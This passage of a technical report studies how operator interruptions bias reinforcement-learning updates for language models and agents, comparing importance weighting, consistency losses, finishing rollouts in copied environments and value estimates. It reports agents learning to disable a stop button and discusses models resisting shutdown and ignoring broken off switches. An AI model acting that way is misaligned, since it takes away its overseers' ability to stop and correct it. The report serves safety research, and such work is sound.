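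| Surviving rollout | Weight | Contribution without weights | Contribution with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no checkpoints | 1 | +1.41 | +3.00 |
| Failure, no checkpoints | 1 | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| Failure, three checkpoints | 8 | −0.71 | −2.67 |

The third rollout represents seven others that an operator probably interrupted, so it largely determines the statistics. The weighted mean is 0.1, but it would have been 0.9 if that rollout had succeeded. The successful rollout without checkpoints would then have contributed +0.33 instead of +3.00.

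Dividing by the sum of the weights also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as groups get larger. Dividing by the number of rollouts that started makes the average weighted score unbiased, but it can reverse the update. If only one of eight rollouts survives, and it succeeds with a score of 1 and a weight of 8, the average weighted score is 8/8 = 1, so its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. With a weight of 16, the average would be 2 and the advantage −1, so training would make the only successful rollout less likely.

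A surviving rollout's own weight inflates the mean it is compared with. The trainer can avoid this by comparing each surviving rollout with the average weighted score of the *other* rollouts in its group, as RLOO does without weights. If the trainer also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected update is exactly the gradient of the uninterrupted objective. If it does divide, even a correctly weighted update approaches its uninterrupted value only in large groups.

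Importance weighting still fails the single-update test based on El Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, because it corrects only the average update, while the spread of updates grows with q. Over a finite training run, two models that differ only in q could therefore end up far apart by chance.

### When growing weights stop an estimate from converging

Armstrong also studied whether weighted averages converge as interruptions become more frequent. Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, considers agents that estimate an action's value by averaging the total reward of whole episodes. Like GRPO, they use the actual results of complete attempts. In episode n, such an agent follows a policy ρ_n that mixes the policy π it wants to evaluate with another policy π′_n:

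$$\rho_n = (1 - q_n)\,\pi + q_n\,\pi'_n$$

This has the same form as the interruption operator. The agent weights each episode by the product of the ratios π/ρ_n for the episode's later actions, then divides the total by either the number of visits (*ordinary* importance sampling) or the sum of the weights (*weighted* importance sampling).

These ratios use more of the data than survivor weights do, because a forced action can count if π might have chosen it too. In the database example, the base policy runs the fix with probability 0.8 and rolls back with probability 0.2. Interruptions change these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, so running the fix gets a weight of 2 and rolling back gets a weight of 1/3, whether or not the action was forced. This assumes that a forced rollback leads to the same score as a chosen one. For forced text that the model would almost never write, the ratio is close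 to zero, and the method amounts to dropping interrupted rollouts.

Armstrong proves that neither average has to converge to the correct value, even if the agent generates every possible episode infinitely often. In one state of his counterexample, action a gives a reward of −1 and action b gives −3. The policy π chooses them equally often, so the state's value under π is −2. The other policy always chooses b, and q_n = 1 − 1/(n log n).

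The agent then chooses action a fewer than two times, on average, in its first million episodes. When it chooses a in episode n, that episode has a weight of n log n, while all the earlier episodes together usually have a weight of roughly n. The ordinary average drops far below −2, and the weighted average jumps to nearly −1. Later episodes gradually pull the estimate away again until the agent next chooses a, with an even larger weight, and this cycle repeats forever.

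The outcome depends on how fast q_n rises.

| Interruption probability in episode n | Do the estimates converge? |
|---|---|
| Stays below some fixed value less than 1 | Yes |
| 1 − 1/log n | Yes |
| 1 − 1/n | Not always |
| 1 − 1/(n log n) | Not always |

The convergent schedule that approaches 1 has the same form as the logarithmic schedule in the 2016 paper, although Armstrong counts episodes and the 2016 schedule counts steps. The faster 2016 schedule, q = 1 − c′/√n, falls outside Armstrong's sufficient condition. With two checkpoints per episode, the chance of escaping interruption at both would be proportional to 1/n, the rate at which he reports that convergence can fail. So a schedule that is safe for Q-learning may be too fast for an agent that weights complete rollouts.

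Estimates also converge under any schedule if the interruption policy assigns at least some fixed positive probability to every action that π might take. This has the same effect as holding q below 1. An interruption policy that always stops the agent doesn't meet this condition.

Even a fixed q can give the weighted reward infinite variance when an agent can repeat itself. In Armstrong's example, an action earns a reward and returns the agent to its starting point with probability p. The variance is infinite if the chance of escaping interruption on each pass is no higher than p. Similarly, if 90% of a coding agent's retries of a command lead to another retry, an interruption probability of 10% per pass is enough to make the variance infinite. A limit on the number of steps keeps the variance finite, but it can still be very large.

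The theorems assume a finite environment and concern the evaluation of a fixed policy. Armstrong leaves out how an agent would update its choices in response to that evaluation. The theorems therefore don't show that a language model trained with these weights would reach the best uninterrupted policy.

Armstrong's appendix shows why the trainer needs the escape probability for the whole rollout. In his example, an agent may pass through two states, and the other policy takes control in exactly one of them each time. Taken separately, each state carries a 50% risk of interruption, so multiplying the two escape probabilities would give an escape rate of a quarter. But no such episode escapes, so the agent never receives the full reward for passing both states. Multiplying would instead underestimate the escape probability if one coin toss decided whether to interrupt at all three checkpoints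 in a rollout. The trainer would then use a weight of 8 when the correct weight is 2.

### Corrections that training systems already make

GRPO and PPO already use importance weights, but these correct only for changes to the policy since the data was sampled. At the first update on a batch, every ratio is therefore 1, whether q is 0 or 0.9. To correct for interruptions, the denominator would have to be the probability under the interrupted policy.

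The importance ratio seems to do little even as a correction for old data. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using rollouts from outdated versions of itself. GRPO performed almost the same as variants that dropped standard-deviation scaling, whether or not those variants kept the importance weights. REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO tolerates old data mainly because clipping limits its updates.

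Large training systems produce such old data because they generate text and train at the same time. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system whose rollout engines run continuously and pause only to install new weights. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AReaL stops generation when new weights arrive, recomputes its stored intermediate results, and continues the unfinished text with the new weights. A single rollout may therefore contain text from several versions of the model. *APRIL* (2025) uses partial rollouts to keep a few very long answers from delaying a batch.

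These systems interrupt the computation, but if the rollout resumes, the pause costs the model no reward. What needs correcting is the difference between versions of the model. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models as teachers using AReaL, gives the two ratios of the method, called *decoupled PPO*:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid h_t)}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

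Here μ is the model version that generated the token, and π_prox is the model just before the current update. The factor w corrects for the token's age. PPO clips only r, so a designer could multiply w by 1/e to correct for interruptions, and PPO would not clip the correction.

However, many systems also limit w. The language model *Motif 3* (2026) was trained with importance weights held between 0.2 and 5. With that limit, a survivor that should count eight times would count only five times, and options behind three checkpoints would appear worth five-eighths of their real score. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) reports that truncating the weights reduces variance but leaves the learned values between those of the target policy and those of the policy that collected the data. For interruptions, this means a compromise between the uninterrupted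 and interrupted objectives.

Truncated importance weights also correct for the slightly different probabilities that the generation software and the training software can assign to the same token. This correction, too, does not depend on whether anyone stopped the rollout.

Asynchronous training can still introduce a bias similar to the one interruptions cause if it discards data. Motif 3's trainer drops rollouts that are more than one update old. If long rollouts exceed this limit more often than short ones, short rollouts will be overrepresented in the remaining data, and neither w nor r corrects for the dropped rollouts.

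### An equation for every rollout

With a KL penalty, the best policy π* satisfies an equation for each possible answer y to a prompt x:

$$V(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(y)$$

V(x) is the same for every answer, so a trainer can sample answers and minimize the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The equation for one answer holds even if other answers never reach the trainer. REINFORCE, by contrast, depends on averages over the model's own rollouts, so missing rollouts change its objective.

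In the earlier two-answer example, A scores 1, B scores 0.9, β is 0.1, and 30% of the rollouts that answer A are interrupted. If the trainer drops the interrupted rollouts, the squared error is zero when A's probability is 0.73, the same as without interruptions. Fewer examples of A remain, but each has the correct score. If the trainer keeps the interrupted rollouts and scores them 0, the best fit uses A's average score, 0.7. A's probability then falls to 0.12, as it does under ordinary training with a KL penalty.

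The idea is older than its use in language models. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced *path consistency learning*, which applies such an equation to any stretch of a rollout:

$$V(h_i) = \sum_{t=i}^{j-1} \Big( r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} \Big) + V(h_j)$$

This formula omits discounting and includes a reference model. The original version rewards entropy instead, and the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a successor, Trust-PCL, that uses relative entropy. The method trains a separate estimate of V and learns from both new and stored rollouts. Because it works on short stretches of a rollout, it can use the part before an interruption.

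*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to language models. Its method, TBRM, applies the equation once to each complete rollout and calculates V(x) from the model's raw outputs for the first token. It needs only one rollout per prompt and no value network, importance weights or clipping.

TBRM provably approaches the KL-regularized optimum from data generated by any policy that covers the relevant behavior, provided that the environment is deterministic and the model can represent the optimal values. In a deterministic environment, the rollouts that survive interruption have the same distribution as rollouts from some uninterrupted policy, so this result also applies to them. The solution therefore doesn't depend on which rollouts an operator interrupted, even if the operator chose the ones that were going badly.

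Interruptions still affect how much data the method needs. Yuan and colleagues' error bound grows when the data contain too few examples of behavior that a candidate policy would often show. If every rollout has at least a 1/8 chance of escaping interruption, the trainer needs to start at most about eight times as many rollouts to get the same statistical guarantee. As q approaches 1, this multiple grows without limit, just as importance weights do.

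The assumption about the model also matters, because a language model uses the same weights for all texts and may be unable to satisfy every equation at once. Training then fits common rollouts better than rare ones, and interruptions affect which rollouts are common. Stopping training early causes the same problem, because the equations determine where training would eventually end but not the path it takes.

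### Is GRPO already off-policy?

Yao and colleagues show a close connection between these losses and group-relative REINFORCE, which is GRPO without division by the standard deviation, importance weights and clipping. They use the current model π_t as the reference, with a penalty coefficient τ, and subtract the equation for one answer from that for another. V(x) cancels, which leaves

$$R_1 - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} = R_2 - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}$$

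They square the difference between the two sides and sum the squares over all pairs in a group. The first gradient step on this loss is exactly the group-relative REINFORCE update, whatever policy generated the answers, so they call the algorithm natively off-policy. On this view, a trainer may drop some samples, because that only changes which pairs enter the loss.

This doesn't make the algorithm safe from interruptions. Only a full solution of the equations is independent of the data, and REINFORCE takes one step before it moves the reference to the new model. Yao and colleagues give an example themselves. Three actions score 0, 0.8 and 1, and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data. The average score is 0.58, so the updates to the three actions are

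$$0.3 \times (-0.58) = -0.174, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$$

The second action gains the most at every step, and the policy converges to it, although the third is better. Solving the equations in full would instead raise the third action's odds the most.

Interruptions would produce the same proportions as in the example if a fixed model chose the three actions equally often and an operator interrupted half of the rollouts with the worst action and five-sixths of those with the best. When the model generates new rollouts after each update, the best action can still catch up, but more slowly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not formally guarantee improvement or convergence.

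### Random tools bring the bias back

The text of a model's answer to a mathematics question determines its score, but when an agent calls tools, the same actions can receive different scores because a website has changed, a test fails at random or another user has edited a file. No policy can then satisfy the equation on every rollout. The best fit depends on the average score in the data, which interruptions can change.

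Suppose an agent can either restart a server or use a workaround. A restart succeeds half the time, by luck alone, and the workaround always scores 0.6. A monitor interrupts 80% of the rollouts in which a restart goes wrong, so 83% of the uninterrupted restarts succeed. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that chooses both options equally often, the agent should restart the server 27% of the time. If the trainer drops the interrupted rollouts and minimizes the consistency loss, the agent learns to restart it 91% of the time.

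Inverse-probability weights would fix this example. Each failed restart that escaped would count five times, and the average score of a restart would return to 0.5. Combining the two methods would therefore bring back the large weights that the consistency loss was supposed to avoid.

Randomness also causes a problem without interruptions. A squared error includes the variance of the result, so a model may reduce its loss by changing its estimates to fit random variation, without making them more accurate. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) explains that an unbiased gradient requires two independent samples of the outcome of the same action. To get these for an agent, a trainer would have to restore the environment to the same state and repeat the action. The paper attributes the problem to "non-linear transitions" and describes TBRM as a way around it.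 But the usual cause is random transitions, and TBRM avoids the problem by assuming that there are none.

Yao and colleagues extend their derivation to agents by treating a whole exchange with the environment as a single answer. Their formula raises the probability of every successful exchange, including those that succeeded because a tool happened to return a good result. A model can change how often it calls the tool, but not the chance that a call returns a good result, so there may be no policy that matches the formula.

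These methods therefore work best with tools that give repeatable results, such as a calculator, a fixed document collection or a test suite in a freshly reset sandbox. They work less well with live systems, where operators have the most reason to interrupt.

### Results at scale

Yuan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of GRPO and TBRM with four rollouts per problem.

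| Benchmark | GRPO, 1.5B | TBRM, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | TBRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| MATH500 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Minerva Math | 28.7 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.5 | 36.1 | 42.5 | 44.1 |

On average, TBRM scored 0.8 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 1.3 points higher with the larger one. The paper says that TBRM consistently outperforms GRPO, but GRPO did better on two of the six benchmarks with the smaller model. With one rollout per problem, TBRM scored lower than GRPO with four, by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger, but each training step took about a third as long.

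These results show that a consistency loss can compete with GRPO on ordinary mathematics training. They don't test the loss's main advantage for interruptions, because the current model generated all the training data at each step. The penalty was also very small, at β = 0.002. With that value and scores of 0 and 1, the equation requires the log-probability of a correct answer to rise by 500 more than that of a wrong one, relative to the reference model. Training probably stopped far from that solution, so we can infer little about the models in the table from the proof that interruptions don't change the solution.

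Yao and colleagues trained models of up to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and tool-use tasks, using off-policy data from older versions of the same model. In their hardest test, where all the data came from the initial model, the settings that learned faster were less stable. Older versions of a model differ from the current one gradually and across all kinds of text, whereas an operator may remove nearly every example of one behavior.

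Moonshot AI used a related loss for its model Kimi k1.5. Yao and colleagues describe a derivation that starts from the same equation but estimates V(x) from the scores in the group, which gives the REINFORCE loss plus a penalty on squared changes in log-probability. Yuan and colleagues question whether such an estimate is accurate when the model is far from the optimum. Interruptions add further error, because the group's average depends on which rollouts survived. TBRM, which learns V(x), and pairwise comparison of answers, which cancels it, don't have this weakness.

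## Can the missing part of an interrupted rollout be supplied?

The missing part can be supplied if the trainer can copy the environment at the moment of the interruption and let the model finish the task in the copy. GRPO's update then has the same distribution as it would without interruptions, however often they occur. If no copy is possible, the trainer can estimate the score the rollout would have earned, but errors in the estimate directly affect the update. Nobody appears to have tested either method on rollouts interrupted under the 2016 scheme. The conditions for a correct update, the database calculations and the examples with groups of eight are original to this report.

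Safe Sarsa, the variant that Orseau and Armstrong proposed, updates with the next action the base policy would have taken, and its table supplies the value of everything after that. Without such a table, a language-model trainer needs either the rest of the rollout or a good estimate of

$$V_0(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^0 \mid h\big]$$

where h is the history at the interruption and R⁰ is the score the rollout would have earned if the model had carried on undisturbed.

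### Finishing the task in a copy

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a version of this for robots. When an operator presses the stop button, they take over the robot's body, and the learning program starts receiving its sensor data from a simulation of the same scene. The program keeps acting and collecting reward in the simulation, so it never loses reward by being interrupted.

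When the operator gives up control, the robot may be far from its work, and the learning program would lose reward while bringing it back. Riedl and Harrison therefore keep the learning program in the simulation while a frozen copy controls the robot. The learning program takes over again once the copy reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever seen.

The test environment is a small grid where an agent earns 10 points per step in one cell and loses 1 point per step elsewhere. A simulated human sometimes presses a button and moves the agent away. The agent can walk to the button and disable it.

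| Interruptions during training | Total reward | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,967 | No |
| Ordinary | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, with the duplicate | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, without the duplicate | 9,758 | No |

When the button was in a different place and steps elsewhere carried no penalty, the agent without the duplicate disabled it every time, while the agent using the full method still left it alone.

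The agent used Q-learning, which the 2016 theorem covers, yet it learned to disable the button under ordinary interruptions. The likely reason, as with Rainbow in the corridor grid, is that the program didn't record the operator's moves as the agent's actions.

Riedl and Harrison offer no proof, and their method depends on the quality of the simulation. The agent may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation, or to seek it if the task is easier.

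Software agents largely avoid this problem because the trainer can copy the environment. When a model is only writing text, the text so far is the whole state. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) uses this to work out which steps of a mathematical argument helped. It feeds the model its own unfinished answer, samples nine continuations by default, and averages their scores. The average is an unbiased estimate of the value at that point, even with a single continuation. A trainer could do the same with an interrupted answer.

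### When a copy gives the right update

Suppose the trainer saves a copy of the state at the interruption, discards the interruption policy's actions, and lets the model continue from the copy without interruption. The trainer then scores the finished rollout and trains on all the model's tokens, including those generated in the copy. The rollout has the same distribution as an uninterrupted one, so the group's mean, standard deviation and advantages also have the same distributions as they would without interruptions.

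Finishing an interrupted rollout in a copy of the environment passes the single-update test based on El Mhamdi and colleagues' definition. Masking and importance weighting both fail that test. Unlike importance weighting, this method also works when q is 1, because the model can try everything in the copy.

The copy has to match the original in everything that affects what happens next, including things the operator could see but the transcript doesn't show. If an operator stops an agent because a disk is nearly full, the disk in the copy must be nearly full too. The model must also have the same weights and sampling settings, and nothing in the copy should reveal to it that the original was interrupted.

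If a monitor cancels a command that the model has already written, the continuation should start by running that command in the copy. Going back a step and sampling a new command would let the model replace the dangerous one, which would then never get the score it should have received.

Each interrupted rollout should also count only once. If the trainer added four continuations of one rollout to a group, the shared beginning would count four times. *TreeRL* (2025) trains on branching answers and reduces this kind of imbalance by dividing each step's advantage by the square root of the number of finished answers that branch from it. Without the division, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.9 points lower on average.

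### Copying an agent's environment

For an agent that uses tools, restoring the text isn't enough, because the text may record the installation of a package that the restored machine doesn't have. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each coding attempt in its own small virtual machine and saves the whole disk after every turn, together with the matching text. Each save stores only the blocks that changed. It doesn't save the contents of memory, because it forbids background processes and waits for each command to finish, so nothing the agent started is still running between turns.

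They use the saved states to retry failed attempts. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 13.9 points higher across three coding benchmarks than with ordinary GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time. Saving state after every turn is therefore practical in long coding tasks. But their method for choosing branches wouldn't suit interruptions. It picks promising points to resume from and, when both initial attempts fail, writes the first new turn using the verifier's feedback, so the resulting scores don't show what the model would have done by itself.

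Programs that keep running between turns are harder to copy. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, can't clone a running container, and that the standard Unix method for duplicating a process copies only one of its threads. The paper describes a system that clones the processes, memory, files and network state together. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can start many copies from the middle of a rollout and return to an earlier state within milliseconds.

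A trainer without such a system can start again and repeat the agent's earlier actions, but this is slower and less reliable. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate graphical interfaces. Restoring a saved state took about 3 seconds, while replaying ten steps took 15.7 seconds in one environment and 11.3 in another. They also warn that a replay can diverge from the original when pages load at different speeds.

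Remote services are even harder to snapshot. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that include the affected state of a remote service, even one with no function for saving it. But no snapshot can include a customer who is waiting for a reply, and restoring one can't undo somebody having read an email. A trainer can copy a customer-service task if another model plays the customer, but not if the customer is real, so the method is most limited on live systems.

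Finishing every interrupted rollout takes about as much model time as training without interruptions, plus the overhead of the snapshots. This matters little if the operator interrupted for safety, but if the aim was to save computation, finishing the rollouts cancels the savings.

### A value estimate at the cut

A trainer that can't continue the rollout can put an estimate in place of the missing score. This is an established remedy for time limits. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits that belong to the task from limits that exist only to make training convenient. If the limit belongs to the task, the agent should know how much time is left. If it doesn't, the learner should treat the last state as though the episode went on from there. With a reward r and a next state s′, the learning target is

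$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

where V̂ is the learner's own estimate of the value of a state. Using an estimate in a target like this is called *bootstrapping*. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard off-policy practice at time limits.

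In one test, Pardo and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps. With bootstrapping at the cut, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. They state that the method is valid for any early ending that the environment didn't cause, which would include an operator's interruption.

PPO can do this because its value network predicts the final score from any partial text. If an interruption comes at history h_k, the trainer uses V̂(h_k) as the final score. In the simplest version, each earlier step t then gets the advantage

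$$\hat A_t = \hat V(h_k) - \hat V(h_t)$$

Plain GRPO has only the group's mean score, which estimates the value of the prompt and doesn't reflect the work done after it. If the trainer gave an interrupted rollout the mean score of the finished ones, its advantage would be zero. The update would have the same direction and the same bias as if the trainer had deleted the rollout before normalization.

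### What the value estimate must get right

The estimate at the cut must equal V₀(h), the expected score if the current model continued from h without interruption. Even then, the update matches the uninterrupted one only for the steps before the cut, because the model never took the later steps.

The earlier database example, in which a monitor interrupts half of the live attempts, shows the difference. Without interruptions, live attempts score 0.8 on average and attempts on the copy of the database score 0.6. The table gives the expected gradient for the log-odds of two choices.

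| What the trainer does with interrupted rollouts | Use the live database | Roll back |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Scores them 0 and masks forced tokens | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Finishes them in a copied environment | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Uses the correct value, 0.8 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Uses a value learned from interrupted scores, 0.4 | 0 | −0.04 |

With the correct value, the agent learns to prefer the live database as strongly as it should, but, as with masking, it is still only half as fast at learning not to roll back.

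In the last row, the value network learns from rollouts that the trainer scored 0. Half of the live attempts then count as failures, so the network predicts 0.4. Using this value at the cut makes the live database and the copy look equally good, so the agent learns no preference between them.

The trainer can correct this by also bootstrapping when it trains the value network. The target for an interrupted rollout is then the network's own prediction V, and the prediction settles where

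$$V = qV + (1-q) \times 0.8$$

For any q below 1, the solution is 0.8. But only the uninterrupted rollouts move the prediction toward 0.8, so at q = 0.9 learning is about ten times slower. At q = 1, every value of V satisfies the equation, and the prediction depends entirely on what the network has learned elsewhere. Möhn's cart experiment had the same problem, because bootstrapping at the boundary would have required values for positions from which no episode had continued.

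The operator must also not know more than the network can infer from the text. If operators stop rollouts that are about to fail for reasons that don't appear in the transcript, the network is trained mostly on the successful ones and its estimate is too high.

Value networks for language models aren't very accurate even without interruptions. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the predictions of a 7-billion-parameter model's value network with the average reward of 256 continuations. The share of predictions within 0.05 of that average rose during training, but only to 65%. When the network had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew toward the end of an answer, so it may be least reliable for late interruptions.

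Sampled continuations were within 0.05 for 70% to 90% of steps. They made each training step up to twice as slow for this model and up to five times as slow for a smaller one. Training still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time, and it avoided the 112 gigabytes of memory that the value network and its optimizer needed.

With GRPO, filling in the scores of interrupted rollouts with even perfect value estimates changes the other rollouts' advantages. Suppose eight rollouts on a prompt each have a 50% chance of success when an operator interrupts four of them. Of the other four, two succeed and two fail. If the trainer gives each interrupted rollout a score of 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 for the finished rollouts alone to 0.35 for all eight, and the finished rollouts get advantages of ±1.41 instead of ±1. The trainer can avoid this by giving each interrupted rollout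 a random score, which is 1 with the estimated probability of success and 0 otherwise. If that probability is correct, the random scores vary as much as real ones.

### Predicting how a rollout will end

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, replaced the missing score with a prediction in real GRPO training. To save computation, their program stopped rollouts whose outcome it could already predict. ESPO instead gave every stopped rollout a score of −1.

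The Precog-RM predictor turns each agent action and each environment response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network combines these lists into one point for the rollout so far. The predictor then compares this point with the average points for earlier successes and earlier failures on the same task. It predicts the outcome whose average is closer, and the difference between the two distances determines its confidence.

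In tests on recorded rollouts, the program stopped only when its confidence passed a threshold. The table gives its accuracy on the benchmarks τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and BFCLv3, which tests calls to software functions.

| Benchmark | Confidence threshold | Rollouts stopped | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.9 | 45% | 84% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.8 | 69% | 74% |
| BFCLv3 | 0.9 | 37% | 90% |
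| BFCLv3 | 0.8 | 56% | 77% |

On a third benchmark, in which agents diagnose simulated patients, predictions were close to chance. The program let most of those rollouts continue. A trainer can't do this after an operator's interruption, because the rollout has already ended.

For the training experiment, Gill and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model on the shopping tasks in τ²-Bench, with 16 rollouts per group. The program checked each rollout after every step and gave any rollout it stopped a reward of 1 or 0, according to the prediction. The predictor compared rollouts either with finished rollouts from the current run alone, or with those plus 16 per task that another model had produced beforehand. In some runs, the first four rollouts in each group always ran to the end. The success rates are means and standard deviations over three runs.

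| Rollouts for comparison | Threshold | Forced to finish | Computation saved | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | none | all 16 | none | 35.0 ± 3.6% |
| Current run | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6 ± 2.1% |
| Current run | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2 ± 2.8% |
| Current run | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8 ± 6.1% |
| Current run | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8 ± 3.0% |
| Also collected beforehand | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9 ± 3.7% |
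| Also collected beforehand | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3 ± 3.4% |

The two settings with a threshold of 0.7 and only current rollouts give the cleanest comparison between forcing some rollouts to finish and letting all of them stop. Forcing four to finish reduced savings by about ten points and didn't raise the average success rate. Results varied less between runs when four had to finish, but three runs per setting are too few to show that forcing them to finish was the cause.

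Gill and colleagues highlight the run that saved 47.3%, because its success rate is within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO's. The model succeeded 20.8% of the time before training, so this run kept 78% of ordinary GRPO's improvement. The run that saved 63% kept only 53%. Wrong predictions thus appear to reduce the improvement, although the model can tolerate a good number of them.

They also report that average reward during training stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO, and take this as a sign that the predicted rewards didn't bias the advantages. This is a weak test, since a predictor could overestimate the reward for one behavior and underestimate it for another without changing the average.

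### How one wrong prediction changes a group

A wrong prediction changes the advantage of every rollout in its group. The table shows two groups of eight rollouts, each with one interrupted rollout whose outcome the trainer predicts incorrectly.

| Group and rollout | Correct advantage | Advantage after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Four successes and four failures, with one success predicted to fail | | |
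| The interrupted rollout | +1 | −0.77 |
| The three other successes | +1 | +1.29 |
| The four failures | −1 | −0.77 |
| Eight failures, with one predicted to succeed | | |
| The interrupted rollout | 0 | +2.65 |
| The seven others | 0 | −0.38 |

The second error does more damage. The correct update is zero, but the model instead learns strongly from a rollout that would have failed.

A cautious prediction doesn't help, because normalization cancels out the size of the gap between scores. If the trainer gave the interrupted rollout a score of 0.01 instead of 1, its advantage would still be about +2.65. With Dr. GRPO, the advantage would be less than 0.01, so estimated scores are much safer with that method.

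Such errors would be common at the accuracies Gill and colleagues measured. If the program stops 69% of the rollouts in a group of 16 and is right 74% of the time, it gives about three rollouts the wrong reward.

The predictor's errors do less harm when they don't depend on which method the model used. If the predictor mistakes a fixed share of successes for failures and a fixed share of failures for successes, the better method still has the higher average score as long as the two shares add up to less than 1. The ranking can change when the shares differ between methods. Suppose one method succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. If the predictor mistakes 30% of the first method's successes for failures and is otherwise correct, the first method appears to succeed only 42% of the time and ranks below the second.

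Interruptions could easily cause errors of this kind. If the trainer gives interrupted rollouts a score of 0 and later uses them as examples of failure, the predictor will predict failure for anything that resembles them. If the trainer leaves them out, the predictor learns only from rollouts that the operator allowed to finish.

Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 adds another error. Gill and colleagues took finished patient interviews and had the model repeat its final diagnosis ten times. In 17% to 34% of the interviews, depending on which of the three main models conducted them, between two and eight of the ten diagnoses were correct. No predictor could have forecast those outcomes with certainty. For the expected update to the earlier steps to be correct, the trainer should use the probability of success, or a random score drawn with that probability, and the probability must be right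 for each history.

### Correcting predictions with a few finished rollouts

A trainer that can afford to finish only some interrupted rollouts can use them to correct its predictions for the rest. Suppose it predicts a score p̂ for every interrupted rollout and then picks a random fraction f of them to finish in a copy. It gives the unfinished ones p̂ and the finished ones

$$\hat p + \frac{R - \hat p}{f}$$

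where R is the actual score. The average is then correct even if the predictions are wrong. For example, suppose interrupted rollouts would succeed 80% of the time, the predictor says 40%, and the trainer finishes a quarter of them. Three-quarters get 0.4, the finished successes get 2.8 and the finished failures get −1.2. The average is 0.8.

Here even a poor prediction reduces the noise. The variance of these scores is 1.12, compared with 2.56 if the trainer gave each finished rollout four times its score and the others 0. Real outcomes would have a variance of only 0.16, so the corrected scores are still noisier than real ones. The correction makes the expected update exact only for the steps before the cut, and only if the trainer compares each rollout with the mean of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

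The four rollouts per group that Gill and colleagues forced to finish could serve this purpose if the program also recorded what it would have predicted for them. The researchers used these rollouts for their true rewards and as examples for later predictions, but not to correct the rewards of the rollouts that stopped.

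## What would meeting the conditions leave unsolved?

Safe interruptibility removes one possible cause of resistance to shutdown, the bias that interruptions introduce during training. A capable model that understands its situation may still resist shutdown for other reasons, such as an instruction to finish its task.

In Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 scheme, the interruption policy takes over with probability q once somebody presses a button or, in an alternative they mention, sends a digitally signed message, so the agent doesn't decide whether to obey. A language model that reads a request to stop still chooses its next action. If its base policy acts as though no interruption will occur, and its reward depends only on the task, it will keep working.

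Safe interruptibility also doesn't give an agent a reason to keep its off switch working. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists what Soares and colleagues required in 2015 of a *corrigible* agent, one that accepts correction. It should tolerate or help attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and stay correctable as it changes. Safe interruptibility concerns only whether the agent tolerates shutdown, and it removes only a learned reason to resist. Suppose the button that disables the interruption in the corridor grid lay on the direct path to the goal. A safely interruptible agent would step on it, because that path would be fastest if there were no interruptions, and would have no reason to repair the off switch afterwards.

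### The incentives of a safely interruptible agent

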